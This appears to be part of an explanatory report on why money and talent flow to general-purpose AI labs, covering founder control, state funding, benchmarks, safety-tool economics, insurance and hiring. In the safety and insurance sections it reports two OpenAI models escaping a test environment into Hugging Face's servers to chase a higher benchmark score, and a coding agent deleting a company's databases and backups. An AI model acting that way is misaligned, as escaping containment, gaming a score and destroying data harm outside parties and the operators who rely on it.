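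That summer they agreed that donations wouldn't pay for the computers they needed, and began negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. Musk proposed that he would choose four directors and the other founders three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people.

On September 20 Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk and Altman about their motives. They told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and that Musk himself feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one. They asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and how AGI related to his political goals. They admitted that they had avoided the question of control because they hoped to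 make money within two or three years.

This email is good evidence that control mattered to the founders separately from money. It also shows that no single motive explains their behavior, since Sutskever and Brockman feared Musk's power, distrusted Altman's ambitions and were tempted by their own shares.

The two sides still disagree about what Musk wanted. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract to give up control of OpenAI later and, when the others asked what would happen if he died, suggested passing control to his children (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). About two weeks earlier, Musk had testified that new investors would have reduced his share, as they did at Tesla, where he started with a majority and now owns about 15% (Ortutay, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, 2026). But Musk still runs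 Tesla, so a smaller stake need not have cost him control of OpenAI.

Short quotations from these documents can mislead. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in a private journal that "we have this great position of power", which sounds like a confession when quoted alone. The entry, which appears in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), goes on to say that this position could disappear very quickly. He was worried about what would happen if Musk started a competitor.

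The court didn't settle any of this. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims on May 18, 2026, after an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

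### Who controls the companies now

Voting rights show who can make decisions without the support of most investors:

| Company | Who has control |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% of most shareholder votes, and a trust that elects most of the board |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Musk, with 85% of votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of votes |
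| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with a majority between them |
| Microsoft and Amazon | No single person or group |

The entry for OpenAI is the least certain. OpenAI calls the non-profit "controlling", but Fortune (2026) writes that the company's restructuring ended the non-profit board's sole control over the business.

Anthropic's seven founders get their votes from a single special share that pays them nothing, and a majority of them decides how to use it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can remove most of the directors but can't directly dismiss Amodei. Anthropic's strategic business partners hold a class of shares with almost no votes. Anthropic also warns investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities.

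Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's share structure with those of Meta, SpaceX and the New York Times. The family that controls the Times says it keeps its votes to protect the paper's independence. Founders can use special shares for ambition or for principle, and companies that make nothing like AGI also have them.

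Microsoft and Amazon are a better test because neither has a controlling founder. Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019, and Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in it. If founders' desire for control were the main cause, companies like these should be investing much less in general AI.

Founder control may still let a company lose more money for longer. SpaceX spent $12.7 billion on long-lived assets for AI in 2025, up from $5.6 billion the year before, and lost $4.94 billion overall, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. Profits from its satellite internet business, Starlink, paid for much of the spending. Zuckerberg could also talk calmly about misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars because Meta's other shareholders can't vote him out.

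### Safe Superintelligence, a company with nothing to sell

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). According to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, the company has said it won't release any product until it has built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. In early 2025 it had about 20 employees and investors valued it at $30 billion.

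Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* reports that Nvidia invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in July 2026. SSI had still not released a product or published any research, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia*.

SSI gives up all present revenue to pursue one very general system. Sutskever's stated reason is that short-term commercial pressure would distract the company. The choice alone doesn't show whether the motive is power, because a founder could decide to have no customers either to rule the world with superintelligence or to make it safe.

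SSI's investors don't need either motive. Suppose an investor thinks SSI has a 5% chance of becoming worth $2 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth when it went public, and will otherwise be worth nothing. That chance is worth $100 billion, about three times SSI's April 2025 valuation of $32 billion, as reported in The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. Delay and new shares would lower the figure, but the investment could still make sense as a gamble.

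Nvidia also had ordinary commercial reasons. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, points out that SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips and that the deal moved it to Nvidia's. And Nvidia saw SSI's secret research before it invested, so it may have had better evidence than outsiders did.

### What states pay for

OpenAI's founders were thinking about state power early on. In July 2017 Musk sent the others an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested it might be a reason to change course. Brockman answered with a three-step plan: a non-profit, then a for-profit company that also made hardware, then a "government project" at an unknown date.

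The government project hasn't happened, but the AI Now Institute calls the US government the industry's "chief enabler" for helping American companies through investment, executive power and a lack of regulation. The US government has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Restrictions on chips and clusters matter most to developers of large general models because those models need the most computing power.

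Military spending does not always seem to favour general-purpose AI. In the 1980s the US government spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The AI Now Institute calls the programme a failure and compares the promises made for it to those made about AGI. Yet its planned military applications were fairly narrow: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles.

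The Pentagon now buys both general-purpose and narrow AI. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total. For its 2026 budget it requested about 17 times as much, $13.4 billion, for autonomous systems, mostly drones, though much of that is for aircraft and boats rather than the AI inside them. In Europe, the defence start-up Helsing, which makes drones and battlefield software, raised $1.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kommersant.

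A drone needs a small, fast model that still works when the enemy jams its radio link. A large general model in a distant data centre is a poor choice for steering it, but general models are more useful for planning and analysing intelligence. Defence money may favour narrow AI more than private investment does. Defence spending is also too small to explain the spending on general models. Even if the Pentagon had paid all of a $200 million contract in 2025, it would have been about 1.5% of OpenAI's revenue that year.

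But the Pentagon cares a lot about how it can use general models. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the designation two to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

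In this dispute, a state wanted control over a general model that private investors had already funded. State power probably affects who may use such models more than whether companies build them.

### Would people who want power act differently?

Someone who wants power more than profit should sometimes give up money for control. Musk may have done this in 2019, when he turned down Altman's offer to invest in OpenAI's new for-profit arm. Altman testified that Musk refused because he would no longer invest in start-ups he didn't control, according to The American Bazaar. Even a 1% stake would have been worth about $12.5 billion at OpenAI's November 2026 valuation. But Musk had written in December 2018 that OpenAI had a 0% chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change, and an investor who cared only about money would also refuse shares in a company that seemed certain to fail.

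Musk's later offer of $97 billion for control of OpenAI is just as ambiguous. Investors valued the company at $852 billion about a year later, so someone who only wanted a profit could have made the same offer.

One of Musk's decisions is better explained by the pursuit of profit than by the pursuit of power. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reports that SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. That is $15 billion a year, more than SpaceX's capital spending on AI in 2025. A founder determined to control AGI would have a strong reason to keep that capacity, unless he planned to use the rent to buy even more.

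Spending more than a project could plausibly earn would also suggest a desire for power, but outsiders can't tell what the investor thinks is plausible. An investment of $100 billion breaks even on average if it has a 5% chance of producing $2 trillion, and loses $80 billion on average if the chance is 1%. Someone who makes the investment may want power or may be too optimistic.

A company's refusal to sell is stronger evidence that profit isn't its only motive. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 and later risked its business with the Pentagon over limits on the military's use of the model. Yet these decisions restricted what Anthropic or its customers could do with AI, which suggests concern about misuse more than a desire to dominate. They may also have helped Anthropic's business, since a reputation for restraint can attract staff and cautious customers.

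Money and power are hard to separate because each helps people get the other. OpenAI says Musk wanted $80 billion to build a city on Mars, so even his demand for shares may have served a larger ambition. Brockman, who warned Musk about an AGI dictatorship, now has a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion. The warning may still have been sincere, since someone can believe in a mission and get rich from it.

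Most investors get no power in return for their money. People who bought Anthropic's shares on the stock market knew that the founders and the trust would control the company. Ordinary shareholders together have 49.9% of the general votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and can't choose most of the board. Investors still valued the company at about $2 trillion. A pension fund that owns these shares only to pay its members' pensions helps finance general-purpose AI just as much as a founder who wants to control it.

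## Is safety too hard to evaluate and sell?

People pay more readily for a product when they can check that it works. This should help makers of narrow AI raise money, because a system with a clear purpose is usually easier to test than a general one. Safety tools should be harder to sell, because they succeed when nothing bad happens, and buyers can't easily tell whether anything bad would have happened without them.

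### Testing a system that has no fixed purpose

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety. If a system is supposed to do any task, they write, "one cannot design appropriate tests" of what people should and shouldn't use it for (quoted in Jaiswal 2025, *The TESCREAL Bundle*). Their abstract contrasts AGI with systems for specific applications, which engineers can evaluate by standard methods (reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society). Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a clear scope instead.

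The essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* compares language models with metal rods. A manufacturer rates a rod for a certain load, length of time and range of temperatures, and anyone can test whether it holds under those conditions. Language models have no such specification, so it is often unclear what would count as a failure.

A hospital can test a mammogram-reading AI on 1,000 old images from patients whose outcomes doctors know. A general model with 200 uses would need 200 such tests, and customers would soon find uses that the developer had not thought of.

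The argument is weaker against a product that uses a general model for a narrow job. A hospital can check a medical assistant's discharge letters against its own records, though those checks would not reveal whether the model could also help someone commit fraud. Narrow systems can also pass tests and then perform worse than expected, as Epic's sepsis tool did in hospitals.

Narrow AI is easier to test than general AI, but general AI attracts more investment, so general models must have advantages that outweigh ease of testing. Their developers also have their own way to show investors that the models are good.

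### Benchmarks as advertising

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method for scoring the results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that most benchmarks are public, so outsiders can repeat the test. AI researchers tend to report a good score on mathematics problems as if it were mathematical ability.

Public scores suit general models especially well. A general developer can enter one model in dozens of benchmarks, from biology to programming, and publish the results in a single table. A company that makes software for ship-cargo claims may have no public benchmark to enter, and a top score on one would matter only to people who deal with cargo claims.

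It is hard to tell how much benchmark scores influence investors, who can also look at revenue and private demonstrations. Investment analysts do pay attention to the scores. When PitchBook assessed Anthropic, for example, it estimated how long a lead on benchmarks lasts.

A score is useful only if the benchmark measures what its name suggests, a property called construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences and called for better evidence that benchmarks have this property. It warns that a high score on a benchmark without construct validity can be irrelevant or misleading.

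In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks that had technical problems or barely separated the models, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models in a similar order, and should agree with each other more than with a knowledge benchmark.

Scores on the reasoning benchmarks correlated with each other, but they correlated about as strongly with scores on the knowledge benchmarks. A developer who advertises top scores in both may be reporting the same strength twice. An investor in a general model may not mind, since agreement across tests suggests the model is better overall, but it matters more to a customer who needs to know how the model will do at one job.

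Safety benchmarks agreed much less. Benchmarks for refusing dangerous requests, detecting unsafe content or avoiding bias often ranked models quite differently from other benchmarks with the same label. Desai and colleagues don't take this disagreement as proof that the tests are bad, because safety may have several parts that aren't correlated.

Some tests seem to be mislabeled. One question in BBQ, a benchmark of bias, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. The models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report when they release a commercial model.

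Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, and found that two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they shared a scoring method than if they shared a subject. They used only single questions and answers, so their results may not apply to tests of agents.

A developer of general-purpose AI can show investors fairly consistent rankings. But a company that sells a safer model or a better filter has to choose among tests that disagree, and a sceptical buyer can point to one it didn't choose.

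### What a safety tool is worth

Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of an AI accident that causes $100 million of damage, and a safety tool cuts the chance to 1%. The tool is worth $1 million a year, because that is how much damage it prevents on average.

The seller would struggle to prove that the tool reduces accidents. A customer that has no accident in its first year has learned almost nothing about whether the tool works, because 98% of companies without it would have had none either. The seller would need to compare many companies that use the tool with many that don't.

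Researchers usually design such a comparison with 5% significance, so that a useless tool would appear to have an effect only 5% of the time. They also aim for 80% power, which means that a tool that works as described would pass the test 80% of the time. The usual formula then gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

Here n is the number of firm-years in each group, where a firm-year is one company observed for one year. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power, and the rest of the formula comes from the two accident rates.

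A seller with 230 customers, and 230 similar companies for comparison, would need ten years to test its tool. In that time it should expect about 46 accidents at the companies without the tool and 23 at those with it, causing $6.9 billion of damage in total. The AI that the tool was meant to make safe would be out of date long before the test ended.

### Lemons

A credence good is one whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the driver still doesn't know whether the old part was faulty. Protection against a rare accident is similar, since a year without an accident looks the same whether or not the protection works.

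In 1970, the economist George Akerlof showed how this kind of ignorance can ruin a market. His example was used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" (a bad one) but the buyer does not.

Suppose a good safety tool is worth $1 million a year to the buyer and costs $600,000 to provide, while a useless one costs $50,000. If half the tools are good and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $500,000. The makers of good tools lose money at that price and leave. Buyers then realise that only useless tools remain and stop buying. If 70% of the tools were good, buyers would pay up to $700,000 and the makers of good tools could stay.

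In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on such a market with 330 people. Participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and earned money for correct answers. For each decision, they could use their own judgment or choose one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons about 15%.

In one version of the experiment, six of the ten systems were lemons. Participants who knew nothing about the systems had a 40% chance of choosing a good one. Others saw an accuracy label, which exposed four of the lemons and raised the chance to 67%. The other two lemons still had good labels, just as a real product can do well on a benchmark and badly in use.

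The labels helped people avoid lemons enough to offset a doubling in their number. But other participants, who saw everything about each system, still gave good systems only about 58% of their decisions and earned around 20% less than they could have. So better information may create less demand for good AI than one would expect.

Prices in the experiment were fixed, so it could not show good sellers leaving the market. Participants also found out after every decision whether it was correct. A company that buys protection against a 2% yearly risk gets no such feedback, so it should have more trouble avoiding lemons than the participants did.

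### Audits have the same problem

An independent auditor could help by telling buyers which developers are careful. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that without audits, careful developers bear the cost of safety while others make the same claims more cheaply. They propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
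| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Check particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice |
| 2 | See more private information and examine the company more broadly | A near-term goal for leading developers |
| 3 | Take less on trust and check more directly | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI, and those organisations would gain from more auditing. But the table also shows how little an auditor can promise at present.

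An audit is itself a credence good, because a customer who reads that a developer passed can't see how hard the auditor looked. If the developer pays for the audit, it may choose a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues want rules against this and an official body to inspect the auditors. Audit results can also become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems.

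### When other people get the benefit

Better tests would not be enough if the buyer bears only part of the damage. Suppose that an accident still causes $100 million of damage, but $80 million of it falls on strangers who can't make the company pay. The tool still prevents $1 million of damage a year on average, yet it saves the company only $200,000. This table shows the most the company would pay each year:

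| | Company bears all $100 million | Company bears $20 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain that the tool works | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Thinks there is a 30% chance that it works | $300,000 | $60,000 |

If the tool costs $400,000 a year to provide, the company will buy it only if it bears all the damage and is certain that the tool works. A perfect test would make the sale possible in the first column, where the company bears all the damage, but not in the second.

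An OpenAI accident disclosed in July 2026 harmed an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two of OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers while pursuing a higher benchmark score. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026), Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face had no say in how much OpenAI spent on containing its models.

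Contracts also move losses away from developers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A customer that paid $50,000 in that period and lost $5 million could recover at most $50,000. Developers still have some reason to be careful, because they cover customers for some copyright claims and could lose business after an accident. CSIS argues that much of the remaining risk falls on small companies and consumers.

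Some safety work is a public good, meaning that everyone can use it at once and nobody can easily keep others from using it. For example, a published method for detecting when a model is deceiving its user might cost $5 million to develop and be worth $1 million to each of 20 developers. Together they would gain $15 million after paying for it, but none would pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for another to pay. Charities and governments fund some of this work, but with far less money than general-purpose developers raise.

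### Where safety already sells

Companies pay for protection when they expect to suffer the damage themselves. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS Software's live databases and their backups in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that the newest surviving copy was three months old. A business that reads about this can easily imagine losing its own data.

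Investors have noticed the demand. Help Net Security reports that AI security's share of US cybersecurity seed deals rose from close to 25% in the second quarter of 2026 to more than 33% in the third. The share rose partly because the total number of cybersecurity seed deals fell slightly in both quarters.

Cybersecurity companies worldwide raised $5.26 billion in the third quarter, their best quarter since 2022, according to Jewish News' *Israeli cyber startups attract nearly half of all global sector funding*. That is only about a twentieth of what AI companies raised that quarter.

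The buyers already have budgets for security. Help Net Security's *Cyber valuations climb as capital concentrates, AI security expands* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of 3,887 executives, 78% said their organisations planned to spend more on security, and AI ranked first among their priorities. A start-up that secures AI agents can ask for part of this money, but few companies budget for preventing their supplier's next model from helping a terrorist.

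Security incidents are also common enough to count. Help Net Security reports incident rates below 20% at companies that gave agents only the access they needed, compared with more than two thirds at those that did not. To detect a difference that large, a comparison would need about 14 companies in each group, by the same formula that gave 2,300 for the safety tool. The true effect may be smaller, since companies that limit access are probably more careful in other ways, but a buyer could still learn something useful within a year or two.

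Three kinds of safety product show how much the buyer's position varies:

| Product | Usual buyer | Who suffers if it fails | When the buyer finds out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security for a company's AI agents | The company | Mostly the company | Often soon, because incidents are common |
| Audit of a model developer | The developer | Customers and the public, as well as the developer | Possibly never |
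| Test of whether a model could help build a weapon | A developer, government or charity | Mostly the public | Possibly never |

Buyers of AI security do not need to be sure of its quality. The venture firm Notable Capital (2026) surveyed security chiefs and found that over 70% already had agents in use, while more than half called their tools for securing AI immature. Notable invests in such tools, so it has an interest in describing a gap in the market. Still, companies are buying unproven products, which suggests that bearing the loss matters more to buyers than having a perfect test of the product.

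This market may also have bad products that buyers can't tell from good ones. Jewish News cites doubts about whether so many similar start-ups can turn investment into paying customers. Seed deals show what investors expect to sell, and some of these companies will probably fail.

### Could insurers pay for safety?

An insurer could solve much of the measurement problem. It pays for accidents at many companies, so it has a reason to learn which tools work and the records to find out. If it had 4,600 similar customers and half of them used the safety tool from the earlier example, it could collect enough data in one year. Careful companies are more likely to buy the tool, so the insurer would still have to adjust for that.

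Many insurers are preparing not to cover damage caused by AI. By April 2026, American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude it from corporate policies, according to CSIS. The approved exclusions are optional, and not every insurer plans to use them.

Companies want insurance against AI risks. CSIS cites a survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies, in which over 90% wanted this cover and more than two thirds would pay at least 10% extra for it. The main obstacle is that insurers don't know what to charge. They can't easily see which models a customer uses or how carefully it uses them, so they fear that the riskiest companies will be the most eager to buy. This is Akerlof's problem in reverse, because the buyer knows more than the seller.

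Generality makes AI harder to insure. An article from the privacy association IAPP, *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, reports that people in the industry expect standard methods to take time to develop because AI has so many uses. One faulty model can also cause losses at thousands of companies at once. If 10,000 companies each have an independent 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million, an insurer can expect to pay about $100 million every year. If they all use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year.

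Existing insurance offers better cover when there is an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover attacks that use AI. But insurers usually write their policies on the assumption that an intruder broke in, so a company whose own AI agent deletes its data, as happened at PocketOS, may not be able to claim.

A few specialists are trying to fill the gap, and they rely on testing. Munich Re did its own evaluation of an AI mortgage-screening tool and insures the tool's performance. Armilla tests a customer's models before covering them, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). From January 2027, Cowbell will sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The market for these products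 is small. CSIS puts the most coverage a customer can buy from the specialists at $25 million to $50 million, and *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes an industry founder as saying that most companies have not bought a policy specifically for AI.

The mortgage tool fits the idea that narrow AI is easier to evaluate. But Armilla refuses to cover anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health, which rules out some very narrow products. A clear purpose makes it easier to estimate how often a system will fail, but it doesn't reduce the cost of each failure.

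*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives a more optimistic forecast, arguing that policies covering billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. The company behind this forecast would profit from such a market because it sells AI insurance, as Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

Even with good insurance, some safety tools would go unsold. Suppose an insurer covers the company's $20 million share of the loss in the earlier example. Once the insurer knows the tool works, it can cut the premium by up to $200,000 a year for companies that use it. It has no reason to pay for the other $800,000 of benefit, because strangers bear that part of the loss.

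## Why do researchers and engineers join general-purpose labs?

General-purpose developers attract skilled people as well as money. According to Stanford HAI, companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models that the research group Epoch AI listed for 2025, and universities working alone built one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba built 42 of the 95. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that less than ten years ago a university group could still train a language model on a handful of chips.

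Most people who work on AI are employed elsewhere, though. Stanford HAI counts about 220,000 people in the United States whose research, data or models show AI skills. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had about 11,000 employees in March 2026, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Even if all of them were AI researchers in America, they would be only about 5% of that 220,000.

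The labs are growing quickly. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, so American employers have fewer newcomers to hire.

### Pay and shares

Anthropic spent $1.71 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, or about $322,000 per employee for three months, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). Nearly two thirds of that was paid in shares. The rest, which includes benefits and payroll taxes, comes to about $460,000 per employee a year.

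Details of some individual packages appear in Financial Express, International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* and a French article, *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* (2026):

| Who | Package |
| --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | $17.96 million in 2025, including $654,000 in salary |
| Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief | Options on 14 million shares in 2024, worth roughly $1 billion when the company went public |
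| Administrative business partner at Anthropic, advertised in May 2024 | Salary of $140,000 to $190,000, plus shares |
| OpenAI staff, after Meta tried to recruit some of them | Retention bonus of $1.5 million |
| OpenAI staff whom Meta tried to recruit in 2025 | Signing bonuses of up to $100 million |

The last figure comes from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was competing with Meta for these people.

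An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, so it becomes valuable if the company grows. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that an employee who received options on $1 million of Anthropic stock in 2024 would now have about $66 million of stock on average, once the options vest (become the employee's to keep). Subtracting the $1 million purchase price leaves a gain of $65 million. Someone who gave this outcome a 5% chance in 2024, and otherwise expected nothing, should have valued the options at more than $3 million.

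Most hospitals have no shares to offer, and a large drug company is very unlikely to grow 66-fold in two years. A narrow start-up can offer a similar gamble. Anysphere's valuation, for example, rose elevenfold during 2025.

Shares also give people a reason to stay. Rao's options, for example, vest over four years. In International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, says that very few people have left Anthropic, because they know what they would give up.

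Hill estimates that 5,100 Anthropic employees hold shares worth more than $1 million. Another firm, Sacra, puts the number at about 2,800, including former employees, but it counts only vested shares and assumes a lower share price. Both firms rely on models because the company doesn't disclose what each person owns. In April 2026, shareholders, including current and former staff, sold about $4.66 billion of shares in a buyback, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026).

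Pay is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic's first employees joined. The company's revenue in 2023 was only $41 million, and few famous venture firms had invested in it, so early staff had little reason to expect the job to make them rich.

### Computers and colleagues

Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 AI chips, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing and a dedicated team of engineers, according to Transformer. A professor who wants to study how such a model learns can't afford to train one. Companies also share less than they used to. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

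Access matters even to people who don't train models. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) lists economists and philosophers who left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Anton Korinek, who studied concentration in the AI market with Vipra, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who rated AI agents with Gabriel. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical professor in these fields, but Hashim thinks access may be even more tempting than money. Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI at about the same time, argued that the decisions companies make out of public view will matter more to AI's future than most people realise.

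Skilled people attract other skilled people. Christopher Kirchhoff, a former Pentagon official who spent three months at Anthropic in 2024, told Weinberg that he was awed by what people posted on the company's internal channels, such as one employee's early demonstration of AI buying a sweatshirt online without help. Working at a lab also carries prestige. Hashim notes that so many people now announce new jobs at OpenAI or Anthropic that the announcements have become a running joke.

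### Belief in the mission

Many staff believe their work will decide humanity's future. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto describes one group who build powerful AI because they think it will save people, and another who would rather do anything else but fear that AI will kill everyone unless they work on it. Either belief is a reason to join a general-purpose lab, since hardly anyone expects narrow AI, such as software that reads mammograms, to have either effect.

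The best evidence that belief can outweigh pay comes from people who left these labs. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

Anthropic tries to hire people who believe in its mission. According to a French article, it asks applicants how they would react if the company abandoned its AI research for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One applicant admitted he would not be happy. Applicants have more reason to give the answer they think Anthropic wants when the shares are worth more.

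### Why money and people concentrate together

Computing power makes a good researcher more valuable. Suppose a researcher finds a way to train models with 1% less computing. The yearly saving depends on how much the employer spends:

| Employer | Yearly spending on training | Value of a 1% saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University group | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Narrow start-up | $20 million | $200,000 |
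| Leading general-purpose lab | $10 billion | $100 million |

The lab could pay this researcher tens of millions of dollars and still gain more than it spent, while the university's saving would barely cover a month's salary. In practice, the lab needs to pay only for what this researcher would contribute beyond the next best applicant, and its advantage disappears if rivals copy the idea. A company that builds narrow AI can also gain in other ways, such as selling more copies of a more accurate product.

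Good researchers also make computing power more valuable, because a team that wastes less of it gets a better model for the same money. This gives investors more reason to pay for chips. Anthropic's spending commitments, mostly for computing, come to about $170 million per employee, spread over many years, based on the total in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

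AI tools could strengthen this link. In the third quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, and by September Claude wrote 90% of the company's code. Code volume is a poor measure of value. But one person who can direct that much work well is worth a lot to a lab, though the lab may eventually need fewer such people.

### Did people or money come first?

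Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). In 2023 its staff still cost more than twice what it earned, so investors were paying for the team well before customers covered its wages. In July 2025 Mira Murati and other former OpenAI researchers raised $2 billion in the first funding round for their new company, Thinking Machines Lab, according to Stanford HAI.

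In other cases, a general-purpose developer has hired a team from an application company as part of a paid deal. The same month, Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a start-up that made AI coding software, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology.

Even the founders who raised money had usually worked in a lab funded by someone else first. Amodei was a vice president of research at OpenAI, where he had far more computing power than a university could have given him. That experience was a large part of why investors later funded him. The famous cases also make raising money look easier than it is, because researchers who leave a lab and fail to raise it rarely make the news.

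Anthropic's founders came before most of its money, but many later employees seem to have joined when the company was already highly valued. At least 82% of the people who worked there in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024, and its valuation rose from $61.5 billion to $350 billion between March and November 2025 alone.

The supply of talent explains which labs get funded better than it explains why investors prefer general-purpose AI. Anthropic's founders could have started a drug company, but they chose general models because they already knew how to build them and thought these models mattered most.

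### How many people work on safety?

Counts of safety staff vary with the method. One count from September 2025 found about 1,100 people working full time on AI safety, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy and other non-technical work. It used staff estimates for about 115 organisations, based partly on their websites, and included only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic. It left out many people at universities and companies who work on safety but don't call it that.

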